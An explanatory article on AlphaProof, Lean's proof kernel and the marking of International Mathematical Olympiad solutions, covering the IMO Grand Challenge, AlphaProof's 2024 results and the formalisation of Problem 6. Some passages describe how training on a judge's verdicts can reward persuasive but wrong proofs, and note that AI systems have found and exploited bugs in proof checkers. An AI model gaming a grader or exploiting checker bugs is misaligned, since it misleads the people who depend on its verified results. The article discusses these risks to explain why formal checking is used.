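# AlphaProof and machine-checked olympiad mathematics: evaluation without a human judge

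## How people mark olympiad proofs and how Lean checks them

AlphaProof is an AI system from Google DeepMind that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that lets a computer check every step. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. A year later, other AI systems reached gold-medal scores on IMO problems with proofs in English, which people had to read and mark.

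The evidence that an English proof is correct is the opinion of the mathematicians who read it, whereas the evidence for a Lean proof is the output of a program that anyone with a copy of the proof can run again. Checking a Lean proof is an example of judge-free evaluation, in which a fixed program, rather than a person or another model, decides whether to accept an answer. Simpler versions are common, since a computer can easily compare a number with an answer key. An olympiad solution is harder to score this way because it must include a valid argument, even when the final answer is right.

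### Marking at the olympiad

Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Regulations*, each country sends up to six contestants, who sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours. Contestants work alone, using only writing and drawing instruments, and write in their own language. They can earn a whole number of points from zero to seven on each problem, so a perfect score is 42.

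Whether a contestant wins a medal depends on how the others score. Normally no more than half of the contestants win one, and gold, silver and bronze are awarded in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. The score needed for gold therefore changes from year to year. It was 29 points in 2024 and 35 in 2025, according to figures Junyan Xu posted on the Lean community's chat forum, in Jiang's thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025).

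Before the contest, the Jury, which consists of the team leaders and a chair, chooses the problems and approves a mark scheme for each one that lists what earns each of the seven points. After the contest, the leader and deputy leader of each team mark their own students' scripts. Coordinators, mathematicians whom the organisers appoint to settle the marks for a particular problem, read the same scripts independently. Two coordinators then meet the leader and deputy to agree on a score and sign for it. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the Problem Captain, who heads the coordinators for that problem, then to the Chief Coordinator, and finally to the whole Jury. To avoid favouritism towards the host country's students, the leader and deputy of the country that proposed the problem coordinate those students' scripts.

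Team leaders and coordinators negotiate the marks, and the leaders have an interest in the outcome. Joseph Myers, who writes Lean versions of IMO problems, described the process in Jiang's thread. Leaders are good at finding something in a script that resembles an item in the mark scheme "if you reinterpret it and look at it sideways". Coordinators reject such claims, hold every script to the same standard, and occasionally point out a mark that the leader has missed. The 2025 olympiad needed 91 coordinators.

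A single point of partial credit can decide a medal, since four complete solutions make 28 points, which was one short of gold in 2024. Ralph Furman argued in the same thread that any student who had solved four problems that year would surely have picked up another point on the other two. Myers doubted this, replying that partial credit on Problems 3 and 6, the last on each paper, is generally hard to get and that the most obvious ideas may earn nothing. Neither of them could look up the answer because the mark schemes are not public. Outsiders have to ask people who marked at the IMO what an unfinished proof is worth there.

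Myers concluded that for AI systems that write in ordinary language, a fair mark has to come from coordinators who have already marked human scripts on the same problem, not from the developers. He also thought that a system that makes many attempts should itself choose which to hand in, and keep the submission to a length a person could reasonably read. Otherwise a company could generate a hundred attempts, have its staff pick the best, and present the result as the system's own performance.

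### What Lean does with a proof

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean in 2013 while he was a researcher at Microsoft (Quanta Magazine, 2020). Like many programming languages, Lean gives every expression a type. For example, the number 42 has the type "natural number", and a name in quotation marks has the type "string". A program that tries to subtract one from the other fails before it runs.

Lean uses types to check mathematical proofs. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term, or expression, of that type. In *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of Lean's official textbook, a proof of "p and q" is a pair that contains a proof of p and a proof of q, and a proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. To check whether a term t proves the statement p, Lean works out the type of t and compares it with p. This is the same kind of check that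 a compiler performs on ordinary code.

Here is a theorem of three lines, adapted from an example in a later chapter of the textbook, Lean's *Tactics*:

```
theorem sample (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro ha
  exact And.intro hb ha
```

The first line is the formal statement. It introduces two propositions, a and b, which can be any statements, such as "n is even" and "n is greater than ten". It then assumes a proof of each, named ha and hb. The claim, a ∧ b ∧ a, comes after the last single colon. The symbol ∧ means "and", and Lean groups the expression as a ∧ (b ∧ a). The word "by" marks the start of the proof.

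The two remaining lines are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof term. `And.intro` combines a proof of p and a proof of q into a proof of "p and q". The second line applies it with ha as the proof of the first half, which leaves b ∧ a to prove. The third line proves this, using hb for b and ha for a. This completes the proof, and Lean accepts the theorem. The finished term, which Lean can print, is little more than the list ha, hb, ha.

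Now change one letter in the last line:

```
theorem sample (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro ha
  exact And.intro hb hb
```

The final hb is a proof of b, but the goal there requires a proof of a, so Lean stops with a type error. *I'm missing something basic about construction in theorems* (Pillsbury, 2022) reproduces the message a learner got from a similar error, which gives the type of the faulty argument and then the type that Lean "expected". The theorem is still true, and Lean's rejection of this proof doesn't show whether another exists. Lean also has no way to make allowances for a slip. A coordinator who found the same one in a long, otherwise sound script would probably recognise what the student meant and deduct one point at most.

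A false statement fails differently because it has no correct proof. In *A Lean Syntax Primer*, the programmer Abramov (2025) defines an age of 42 and a birth year of 2025 minus the age, and proves in Lean that the two add up to 2025. When he changes the birth year to 2023 minus the age and leaves the theorem alone, Lean rejects the old proof, with an error message stating that a tactic has proved the remaining equation false.

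A theorem can get past this stage without a proof if someone writes `sorry`, which Lean accepts in place of a proof of any statement. People use it to outline a long argument, check that the outline holds together, and then replace each `sorry` with a proof. Lean prints a warning wherever `sorry` occurs, because it accepts the word for false statements too. Lean's reference manual also describes theorems that look complete but depend on an earlier result containing a `sorry`. The editor's check marks do not reveal this, but a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem does, because Lean treats each `sorry` as an extra axiom and the list names it. In a prose proof, the word "clearly" can hide a gap, and only an attentive reader will notice it.

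Tactics can be large and complicated programs, and some of them search for a proof on their own. Users don't have to trust them, because Lean passes the term they produce to the kernel, the small part of the system that checks every step of a finished proof. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own kernel, the kernel infers the type of the proof term and tests whether it equals, by definition, the type that the user declared. Two expressions are equal by definition if they become the same once the kernel has unfolded the definitions in them and carried out the computations. If a faulty tactic had let the second version of the sample theorem through, the kernel would have found the mismatch during this test.

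Logicians call this division of labour the de Bruijn criterion. Any method may search for the proof, as long as a small, simple program checks the result. This suits AI well because a neural network is an extreme case of a search method whose workings nobody can inspect. The Lean kernel is also small enough for outsiders to write their own versions and compare the results. Lean's *Checker "nanoda"* lists one of these, nanoda, as useful for cross-checking the official kernel.

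Most proofs draw on Mathlib, the community's shared library of mathematics written in Lean, which supplies definitions (prime number, polynomial, angle) and theorems. The university course notes *Lecture 5 — Advanced Lean* explain that Mathlib and the tactics may contain bugs, but a proof that uses them is still sound because the kernel checks the final term independently. A badly chosen definition would not make any proof invalid, but it would change the meaning of theorems stated with it.

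### Why do without a judge

Marking errors matter less in a contest among people than for a system that produces many attempts at a problem, few of them correct. Suppose a system writes a hundred attempts at a hard problem and one is right. If the judge accepts every correct proof and one in twenty wrong ones, the judge will pass the right attempt and about five wrong ones, so about five out of every six accepted proofs will be wrong.

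Training can make this worse. If a system earns a reward whenever the judge accepts its proof, training reinforces whatever led to acceptance. That includes sound reasoning, but it may also include a confident tone, a familiar layout, or an "it is easy to see" placed where the argument breaks. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the reward depends on the judge's verdict rather than on whether the proof is correct. How much damage this does depends on the judge. The IMO's procedure, with two independent readings and a route of appeal, would be hard to fool, but it is much too slow for the number of attempts made in training. The practical alternatives are quicker human readers or another AI model, and both are easier to mislead.

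A proof's style doesn't affect whether the kernel accepts it, since comments never reach the kernel and variable names make no difference. Lean's logic also treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a principle known as proof irrelevance. Developers can therefore run a search on as much computing power as they can afford and keep any proof that passes. Andy Jiang opened his thread on the 2025 olympiad by giving this as the main advantage of formal systems.

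Jason Rute asked in that thread whether people would read an AI system's claimed solution to an open conjecture if it came in English rather than Lean. Martin Dvořák answered "No," and Chris Birkbeck said he would not trust such a solution enough to spend more than about ten minutes on it.

An AI system that cannot persuade a formal checker can still exploit a bug in it, and Myers noted that AI systems have been able to find bugs in the checking process during training. Lean's reference manual puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same class as deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends stricter checks for them. A bug is still an easier problem than a gullible judge. Once someone finds it, developers can fix it and recheck every earlier proof, but nobody can remove one bad habit from a panel of judges and repeat their marking.

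The manual also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. The kernel checks only the first. Somebody has to translate the olympiad problem into Lean, a step known as formalisation, and if the translation is wrong, the kernel will still accept any valid proof of the mistranslated problem.

### The IMO Grand Challenge

Evaluation without a human judge came to olympiad mathematics in September 2019, when de Moura (2019) announced the *IMO Grand Challenge* on the Lean forum. The task was to build an AI that could win a gold medal. When asked about a reward, de Moura offered glory and "AI legend status", but there was no prize money.

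The IMO Grand Challenge had a distinctive format, which its organisers called formal-to-formal, or F2F. The AI would receive each problem as a formal statement in Lean and would have to return a formal proof. The challenge's web page listed further rules, all provisional. There would be no partial credit. The AI would have the same time as a human contestant, four and a half hours for each set of three problems, with no limit on computing power and no internet access. Its developers would have to release the program as open source before the first day of the olympiad. Lean's kernel would have to check each proof within ten minutes, which the organisers estimated was about as long as a human judge spends on a student's solution.

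Under F2F rules, each problem scores either zero or seven, so the total is always a multiple of seven. Gold in 2024 required 29 points, which a student could reach with four complete solutions and one point of partial credit. A system under F2F rules would have needed five complete solutions, for 35 points.

The organisers reworded their reason for the format. The first version of the page began with the words "To eliminate the need for human judges". Within five hours of the announcement, the mathematician Johan Commelin (2019) objected in *F2F*, asking whether human judges would then be unable to say why they should trust Lean's solution or why it deserved a gold medal. Patrick Massot thought the phrase would offend IMO judges and suggested a gentler one. Rute proposed treating the project as a separate contest for computers, like computer chess, with a proof checker as the natural referee.

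Daniel Selsam, answering for the organisers in Commelin's thread, wrote that they wanted everyone to agree on the scoring before the test and feared a controversy afterwards if the result rested on human judges instead of the kernel. He did not mention the risk that a machine learns to deceive a marker, which becomes a pressing reason for formal checking when machines are trained on a judge's verdicts. The page later gave the reason as "To remove ambiguity about the scoring rules", which fits Selsam's explanation better than the original wording did.

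Selsam admitted to a second aim that conflicted with the first. The organisers also wanted to reward ideas, as the olympiad does, but a kernel will accept a proof made of a vast number of tiny steps that no person could follow. If some decision procedure had won gold that way, he would have attributed it to a quirk of the test, not to progress in AI. The ten-minute limit was partly a response to this problem. A proof that relied on heavy machinery would have to include verified versions of all of it and still finish in time, and the organisers could shorten the limit if they wanted higher-level proofs. The limit is a crude substitute for a human sense of what counts as an idea, but it can be enforced automatically.

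There was a similar question about which library theorems a proof could use. Selsam at first planned a special collection containing only the theorems that students may cite without proof. Others on the forum thought this would be a lot of work for little gain, since most of Mathlib is irrelevant to olympiad problems. Floris van Doorn could not think of any result in it that would help at the IMO but that contestants could not cite. Within two weeks Selsam had been persuaded that any formal proof the kernel could check in a reasonable time should count.

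A year later Shin (2020), in *Non-F2F format*, asked whether the challenge should also have a version in ordinary language, as human contestants face it. He thought the rules were formal mainly because human judges are subjective, and that the harder task might be worth the trouble. Selsam disagreed, arguing first that writing a formal statement is far less work than checking an informal proof by hand. That has generally held up well, though it assumes that the person writing the statement gets it right, and Selsam added that a human would have to verify any automatic translation. He also knew of nobody who thought it plausible that a system could win gold in ordinary language without solving the problems formally inside.

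The forecast proved wrong in July 2025, when Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal score for proofs in English. Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, observed that a formal version of the problems had turned out not to be necessary. Some on the forum suggested relaxing the challenge's rules to accommodate this result. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, an IMO gold medallist, rejected this, writing that the intent "was absolutely to demand the use of interactive theorem provers and open source methods".

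By then the organisers had long promised on their page a proposal for encoding IMO problems in Lean, with broad agreement on the protocol. Shortly before the 2025 olympiad, Myers knew of no plan for a single standard Lean version of that year's problems. Buzzard had written to the IMO's organisers to suggest an official one but received no reply. He warned that AI teams could therefore choose how to state each problem, and might privately try several versions until they found one on which the machine could make progress.

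## AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

Google DeepMind gave AlphaProof the 2024 olympiad problems in much the same format as the Grand Challenge, with formal statements as input and formal proofs as output. The system did not meet the challenge's other conditions, since it ran for days on some problems and the company had not released it as open source. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported the results and outlined the method, and a full paper followed in *Nature* in November 2025. Wieser (2024) announced the results on the Lean forum in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, where he and other members of the project answered questions and Lean users examined the proofs in detail.

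### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm DeepMind had used to train programs to play chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many moves and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to a reward. AlphaProof is rewarded when Lean accepts a finished proof, just as a Go program is rewarded for winning a game.

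A Go program can practise by playing against itself, but a theorem prover needs theorems to work on, and people had written too few of them in Lean. So DeepMind trained a version of Gemini, its general-purpose language model, to translate problems from ordinary language into formal statements. It turned about a million problems into many more statements, 80 million according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the *Nature* paper. At least part of the increase came from translating each problem in many ways, as Jason Rute reported in Wieser's thread after watching a talk by David Silver, one of the project's leaders.

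The translations included only the problems, so AlphaProof had to find the proofs itself. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a blog analysis that draws on a talk by team member Thomas Hubert, DeepMind first trained the proving model on Mathlib, from which it learned the kinds of steps that people usually take in Lean.

Translation errors did little harm at this stage, because AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement and could learn from a faulty translation as well as from a correct one. For example, the square of every whole number greater than 1 is larger than the number itself. If a translator leaves out "greater than 1", the statement becomes false, because the square of 1 is 1. AlphaProof could still learn by disproving it, and Lean can check a disproof as easily as a proof, since a disproof is a proof that the statement is false.

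The search for a proof resembles a board game, with Lean enforcing the rules. In Rute's summary of Silver's talk, the position is whatever remains to be proved and a move is a tactic. In the sample theorem of the previous section, the tactic `apply And.intro ha` changed the position from a ∧ b ∧ a to b ∧ a. The language model proposes several tactics for the current position, and Lean runs each one and returns either a new position or an error. The possible continuations soon form a large tree, and most branches don't lead to a proof, so AlphaProof uses a learned estimate of how promising each move is to decide which branches to explore further. If it reaches a position with nothing left to prove, it has a complete proof for Lean to check.

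Each proof that passes becomes training data. The model becomes more likely to propose the tactics that worked, which helps it prove harder statements, and it then trains on those proofs in the next round. DeepMind ran this loop for several weeks before the olympiad.

Human readers could not have checked this many attempts. At the Grand Challenge's estimate of ten minutes per solution, checking just one attempt at each of 80 million statements would take one person about 1,500 years of nonstop work.

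### Training during the contest

AlphaProof kept training after it received the contest problems. When it could not solve a problem directly, it generated variations of it, tried to prove or disprove each one, and learned from the successes until it found a full solution to the original.

DeepMind's announcement gives no examples of these variations, but Problem 2 has an obvious one. The problem asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is constant from some value of n onwards. The pair a = 1, b = 2 fails, for example, because the divisor alternates between 3 and 1. A simple variation is to fix b at 1 and ask which values of a work. The greatest common divisor of aⁿ + 1 and a + 1 is a + 1 when n is odd and at most 2 when n is even, so it becomes constant only if a is 1. This variation is much easier than the full problem and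 suggests its answer, a = b = 1.

Easier variations help because a search that never succeeds has little to learn from. In Wieser's thread, Rute pointed out that a single hard problem still provides some signals, such as a tactic failing or completing part of the proof, and that variations make these signals more diverse. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, Hubert suggested in his talk that this stage was crucial. AlphaProof adapted its model to each problem separately and did not carry the changes over to other problems.

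A stuck student may also try a simpler case first, though not on this scale. The extra training makes AlphaProof's score harder to compare with a student's, but it does not affect whether the proofs are correct.

### From the exam paper to a Lean proof

The olympiad's organisers provided the problems, and people at DeepMind translated them into Lean by hand. DeepMind's own model had already translated a million problems, but a mistranslation that was harmless in training could have ruined the test, because AlphaProof would have spent days on the wrong problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who marked the solutions, qualified the result by mentioning the manual translation, but added that "the essential mathematics was done by the program". The LessWrong discussion *AI achieves silver medal standard solving International* quotes his remarks.

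Translating a problem into Lean could be hard. In Problem 5, a snail must cross a grid containing hidden monsters, and the task is to find how many attempts it needs to be sure of getting across. The idea of a strategy for the snail is easy to understand, but the Lean statement has to define it, including what the snail has learned from earlier attempts and how it chooses its next path. DeepMind's experts took more than a day to write the statement, according to the account of Hubert's talk in *AlphaProof and the IMO*. In Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, the computer scientist Ramón López de Mántaras commented on the *Nature* paper and listed the human expertise needed for formalisation among the method's limits, along with its enormous demand for computing power.

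Problems 1, 2, 5 and 6 are "determine" problems, which ask for an answer and a proof that it is correct. Lean can check a proof of "the answer is 2", but someone or something has to propose the 2. DeepMind used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a publicly available model, to propose answers. The model could also run Python programs and had a few worked examples to imitate. The number of candidate answers was in the hundreds, according to a passage of the *Nature* paper that Oliver Tacmon quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, the thread opened by Wieser (2025). Hubert's slides gave about a hundred. Gowers spoke of several hundred, many of them equivalent to one another, which may explain the difference.

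AlphaProof then tried to eliminate them. Problem 1 shows how this can work. It asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The guess "all integers" would fail because for α = 1 and n = 2 the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. The guess "only zero" would also fail, because it leaves out α = 2, for which the sum is 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1), always a multiple of n. The right answer, the even integers, has no such counterexample. According to Gowers, AlphaProof ruled out many candidates by finding simple counterexamples and ended up with a short list to work on seriously.

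DeepMind did not give AlphaProof the answers, although many readers of the published solutions thought it had. The theorem for Problem 6 contains the number 2, which contestants had to find for themselves, and a commenter quoted in the LessWrong discussion took this to mean that the system only had to prove a result it had been told. Gowers replied, "It wasn't told what to prove." On the Lean forum, Floris van Doorn asked whether the statement had left a blank for the answer, and Wieser confirmed that it had. The published theorem includes the answer that AlphaProof filled in. Kevin Buzzard, who wrote that he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds" if the system had been given the answers, also confirmed that it had worked without them.

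The guessing stage produced the right answer among its candidates for all four problems, but the system could not prove the answer to Problem 5. The table shows the results for the whole exam. The contestants' figures come from DeepMind's announcement and *AlphaProof and the IMO*.

| Problem | Subject | Contestants with full marks | AI result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Most | AlphaProof proved that the answer is the even integers | 7 |
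| 2 | Number theory | About a third | AlphaProof proved that only a = b = 1 works | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | 8 | No solution | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | Most | AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, found a proof | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | About a third | Right answer among the guesses, but no proof | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | 5 | AlphaProof proved that the answer is 2 | 7 |

The total of 28 out of 42 was a silver-medal score, one point below the gold threshold of 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. Five contestants solved Problem 6, fewer than solved any other problem that year.

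The students had nine hours for all six problems. Google DeepMind reported that its systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. The one solved within minutes was probably the geometry problem, which AlphaGeometry 2 solved in 19 seconds. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) reports that AlphaProof took more than 60 hours on some of its problems.

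DeepMind also tried for the missing point. Hubert said in his talk that AlphaProof had seemed close to proving an intermediate result on Problem 3 that might have earned one point of partial credit, so the team let it run for an extra day, without success. The point would have raised the score to 29. Unlike the rest of AlphaProof's points, it would have required a person to judge the result against the mark scheme, because Lean could have confirmed that the result was true but not that it was worth a mark.

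### What the markers had left to decide

Gowers marked the solutions with Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the 2024 olympiad problems. Both had won gold medals at the IMO as students. They awarded points under the same IMO rules used for human contestants. DeepMind's announcement does not describe their marking process, but the nature of the solutions limited what they had to decide.

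Markers of a student's script spend most of their effort checking whether the argument holds. Lean had already checked this for Problems 1, 2 and 6, so a proof it accepted earned seven points unless there was an error in the question or the answer.

A Lean statement would pose the wrong question if it differed from the problem on the exam paper. Few people were better placed than Myers to notice a difference. Before the olympiad, he had written his own Lean statements for every shortlisted problem outside geometry, with full formal solutions for a few, including those that became Problems 1 and 6. He wrote a formal solution to Problem 2 during the olympiad. Even so, a person still had to read and understand both statements to judge whether they matched.

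Lean could accept an answer that a coordinator would give no points. Suppose a system fills the blank in Problem 1 with "the set of all α for which every such sum is a multiple of n". This is true, and the proof takes one line, because the answer repeats the question. Wieser said the team had used some technical tricks to stop AlphaProof from filling the blank with something that changed the type of the equation, but a repetition of the question has the right type. Mathematicians agree that "the even integers" is an answer and that the repetition isn't, although neither the olympiad nor Lean has a general definition of what counts. In 2024 the check would have taken a moment, since the answers were "the even integers", "(1, 1)" and "2". A year later, in Jiang's thread, Myers wrote that formal proofs are easier to mark if the only possible scores are zero and seven, apart from this "determine"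 issue and provided that the statements are correct.

The geometry solution did not come from Lean, so 21 of the 28 points were for proofs that the kernel had checked. The Grand Challenge's rules required Lean for everything, so the score under them would have been 21 even if the time limit had been waived.

Because DeepMind published the Lean proofs, readers could check the proofs behind those 21 points themselves instead of relying on the two markers, although this can take some care. When Timothy Chow copied another of AlphaProof's proofs from the *Nature* paper, for a problem from the Putnam undergraduate competition, Lean reported an error. Alex Meiburg explained in the Wieser thread of 2025 that a tactic in the proof had changed since AlphaProof used it. The published text is a list of tactics from which Lean rebuilds the proof term, so a reader needs the same version of the tactics.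 Wieser told Chow where to find the right one. Installing the old version fixes errors of this kind.

Checking the proofs in Lean could not settle whether the score deserved comparison with a silver medal. Buzzard's first response on the forum was to ask whether you can claim a silver medal if one problem took you three days. Wieser answered that there were probably other requirements, "such as being human and under 20 years old". Gowers thought that students with that much time per problem would undoubtedly have scored higher, but he expected the times to come down and considered the result well beyond what automatic provers had managed before. People could make these judgments about the contest conditions without questioning whether the proofs were correct.

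### Correct proofs that are hard to read

Lean users who opened the proofs found them bizarre. Van Doorn called them "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing". Where a person would write `u (-a)` for the value of a function u at −a, AlphaProof wrote `u<|@@↑(( (-a )))`, in which the extra symbols do nothing. Jireh Loreaux found syntax he had not known was valid. The proofs on DeepMind's website are readable mainly because Lean experts on the project added comments afterwards. One of them explained that the proofs "can be a bit annoying to understand otherwise".

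The strangest passage is the opening of the proof of Problem 2, an induction on the number 12, which AlphaProof wrote as (10)+2. Induction proves a claim about every whole number by proving it for 0, then proving that if it holds for any number k, it also holds for k + 1. Because 12 has nothing to do with the problem, the case of 0 was the original problem, and AlphaProof solved all of it there. The remaining step was to show that the theorem implies itself. Lean has a tactic called `assumption` for such steps, but AlphaProof used an obscure alternative, `congr 26`.

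The induction is pointless but valid. Deleting it and keeping AlphaProof's argument for the case of 0 leaves a good, normal proof. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, this proof more or less matches the nicest of the official solutions, which depends on the number ab + 1.

For that argument, let g be the eventual value of the greatest common divisor. Since ab + 1 shares no prime factor with a or b, Euler's theorem gives an exponent k for which aᵏ and bᵏ both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by ab + 1. Choose a large n that is one less than a multiple of k. Multiplying aⁿ + b by a gives aⁿ⁺¹ + ab, which leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab and is therefore divisible by ab + 1. Since a and ab + 1 share no prime factor, ab + 1 must divide aⁿ + b itself. It divides bⁿ + a for the same reason, so it also divides g. Now choose a large n that is a multiple of k. Because g divides aⁿ + b, so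 does ab + 1. But aⁿ + b now leaves the same remainder as 1 + b, so ab + 1 divides b + 1, which is possible only if a is 1. By symmetry, b is also 1.

AlphaProof did this in a different order. It first showed that a and b must both be 1 if ab + 1 divides g, then proved that ab + 1 does divide g. A person would be less likely to work out the consequences of a fact before knowing it was true, but the logic is the same.

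The proof of Problem 6 is further from anything a contestant would write. The problem is to find how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take when f is a function on the rational numbers that satisfies at least one of two equations for every pair of inputs. A human solution proves general facts about f, for example that it never takes the same value twice, and uses them to limit the possibilities. *AlphaProof and the IMO* found no such general facts in AlphaProof's proof, which it calls "about as low of a 'low road' as a solution could possibly take". The system applied the equations repeatedly, split the problem into a long series of cases, and eliminated them one at a time.

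The proof resembles what Daniel Selsam feared when he helped design the Grand Challenge, a correct solution that earns full marks without containing much of an idea. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* agreed that the solution "wasn't very insightful" but found it interesting that the system had managed a proof at all. Gowers was more impressed by the solutions he marked. He told Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) that he was surprised that the AI sometimes came up with clever ideas, and DeepMind's announcement quotes him praising a "non-obvious construction". Both views can be right, since finding the number ab + 1 takes some ingenuity and grinding through cases takes very little. Each solution earned seven points, so the marks do not reflect this difference.

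### Would a student have received full marks?

Van Doorn thought a human contestant would get seven points for a script that began "We start by doing induction on (10)+2", because IMO markers are very forgiving of wrong or irrelevant material as long as the right material is also there. Kevin Lacker agreed that the student would deserve full marks and pointed out that nothing in the proof was wrong. He thought people just dislike it when someone takes a needlessly complicated route instead of an obvious simple one. Bhavik Mehta linked to an account of the marking of Problem 3 that year and remarked that some of the attempts in ordinary language were just as nonsensical.

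For Problem 2 they were very probably right. Myers mentioned in Wieser's thread that his own formal solution followed a simple argument by the mathematician Ben Green in the mark scheme. That argument later appeared as the third official solution, and AlphaProof's proof resembles it. A coordinator who translated the proof into English would have recognised the main steps from the mark scheme and crossed out the induction.

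The proof for Problem 6 would have been harder to mark. It doesn't follow the official solutions, so the coordinators would have had to verify every case, and one overlooked case can invalidate such an argument. A correct proof would still have deserved seven points, but confirming it would have taken them much longer, and they might have missed a gap or suspected one that wasn't there. A tired reader may reject an unreadable proof that is correct, just as they may accept a persuasive one that is wrong. Lean prevents both errors because it checks every case in the same way.

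Lacker compared the useless steps to the moves of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, which would play almost at random once it was winning, because a win by one point counted as much as a win by twenty. A proof with a pointless induction earns the same reward as a proof without one. When Adam Topaz asked whether shorter proofs should earn more, Lacker replied that the IMO doesn't give extra points for them either. Kim Morrison thought the odd syntax showed that AlphaProof was closer to "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean" than to a model imitating human proofs. Myers suggested instead that the useless steps might give AlphaProof time to work out the next useful one, since language models sometimes give better answers when they can produce some filler first. Nobody in the thread tested this, and Lacker's explanation needs fewer assumptions. On either account, AlphaProof had not learned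 to make its proofs look convincing, which is to be expected because its training never depended on a reader's opinion.

People made the comments, cleaned-up versions and explanatory videos after the proofs had passed. David Renshaw's video about the solution to Problem 2 used a heavily tidied version of it. Mathematicians may not always need this help. Morrison argued that a researcher often wants to know only whether some smaller statement is true before building on it, and that a reliable "yes" would be valuable even if nobody could follow the proof. By May 2026 DeepMind was using AlphaProof in roughly this way, as a tool that a larger AI agent could use for particular proofs, according to *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026).

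## Turning Problem 6 of 2024 into a Lean statement

Lean checked AlphaProof's proof of Problem 6 against a formal statement that people at DeepMind had written. Lean's kernel can't check whether that statement matches the exam paper, so a person has to compare the two. The code below is the theorem DeepMind published. Lines beginning with two dashes are comments, which Lean ignores. They contain the English wording as Chen (2024) reproduces it in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*.

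```
theorem imo_2024_p6
    -- A function f : ℚ → ℚ is called aquaesulian if ...
    (IsAquaesulian : (ℚ → ℚ) → Prop)
    (IsAquaesulian_def : ∀ f, IsAquaesulian f ↔
    -- for every x, y ∈ ℚ,
      ∀ x y,
    -- (first equation) f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y
      f (x + f y) = f x + y ∨
    -- or (second equation) f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).
      f (f x + y) = x + f y) :
    -- Show that there exists an integer c ... find the smallest
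    IsLeast {(c : ℤ) |
    -- for any aquaesulian function f
      ∀ f, IsAquaesulian f →
    -- (no English counterpart)
      {(f r + f (-r)) | (r : ℚ)}.Finite ∧
    -- at most c different rational numbers of the form f(r) + f(−r)
      {(f r + f (-r)) | (r : ℚ)}.ncard ≤ c}
    -- (the answer)
      2
```

The symbols ∀, ∨ and ↔ mean "for all", "or" and "exactly when". ℚ is the set of rational numbers, ℤ is the set of integers, and Prop is the type of propositions.

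The exam paper defines a new word, "aquaesulian". The Lean version instead assumes that there is a property named IsAquaesulian, which a function has exactly when it satisfies the condition on the equations. Assumptions need care because if a translator accidentally writes two that can't both hold, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. This assumption is safe because the condition doesn't mention IsAquaesulian, so exactly one property satisfies the assumption.

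Lean also has ordinary definitions, and Myers prefers them in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, a public guide to writing such statements. He calls DeepMind's conversion of definitions into assumptions artificial, and thinks a useful AI system should handle a problem with several separate definitions. Google prefers assumptions in *The formal-imo benchmark*, its collection of olympiad problems in Lean, because they resemble the style of miniF2F, a widely used test set of competition problems.

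The position of "or" matters more. In both versions it comes after "for every x and y", so a function may satisfy one equation for some pairs and the other equation for the rest. If a translator had required a single equation to hold for every pair, a short argument shows that f(x + y) would equal f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. Then f(r) + f(−r) would equal f(0), which is 0, so it would have only one possible value and the answer to the problem would be 1 instead of 2.

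`IsLeast` combines two claims. The first is that 2 belongs to the set of integers c that work as a limit, which also proves that such an integer exists. The second is that no smaller integer belongs to the set. A single example, such as f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, is enough to prove the second claim. For r = 1, the sum f(r) + f(−r) is 1 − 1 = 0, and for r = 1/2 it is −1/2 − 3/2 = −2. The sum takes two values, so a limit of 1 is too low.

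### Infinite sets of size zero

The clause that ends in `.Finite` requires the set of values f(r) + f(−r) to be finite. The exam paper has no such clause and doesn't need one, since a set with at most c members can't be infinite. The Lean version needs it because of `ncard`, which counts the members of a set. A Lean function must return a value of the right type for every input, so `ncard` must return a natural number even for an infinite set. Mathlib's developers chose what the library's documentation calls "the junk value of zero".

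Without the extra clause, Lean would count a function with infinitely many values as having none, so it would satisfy any limit of zero or more. The theorem would then restrict only functions with finitely many values. The answer would still be 2, because no aquaesulian function has infinitely many. But a contestant has to rule out the infinite case, while a prover could handle it in one line, and Lean would accept the weaker proof without a warning.

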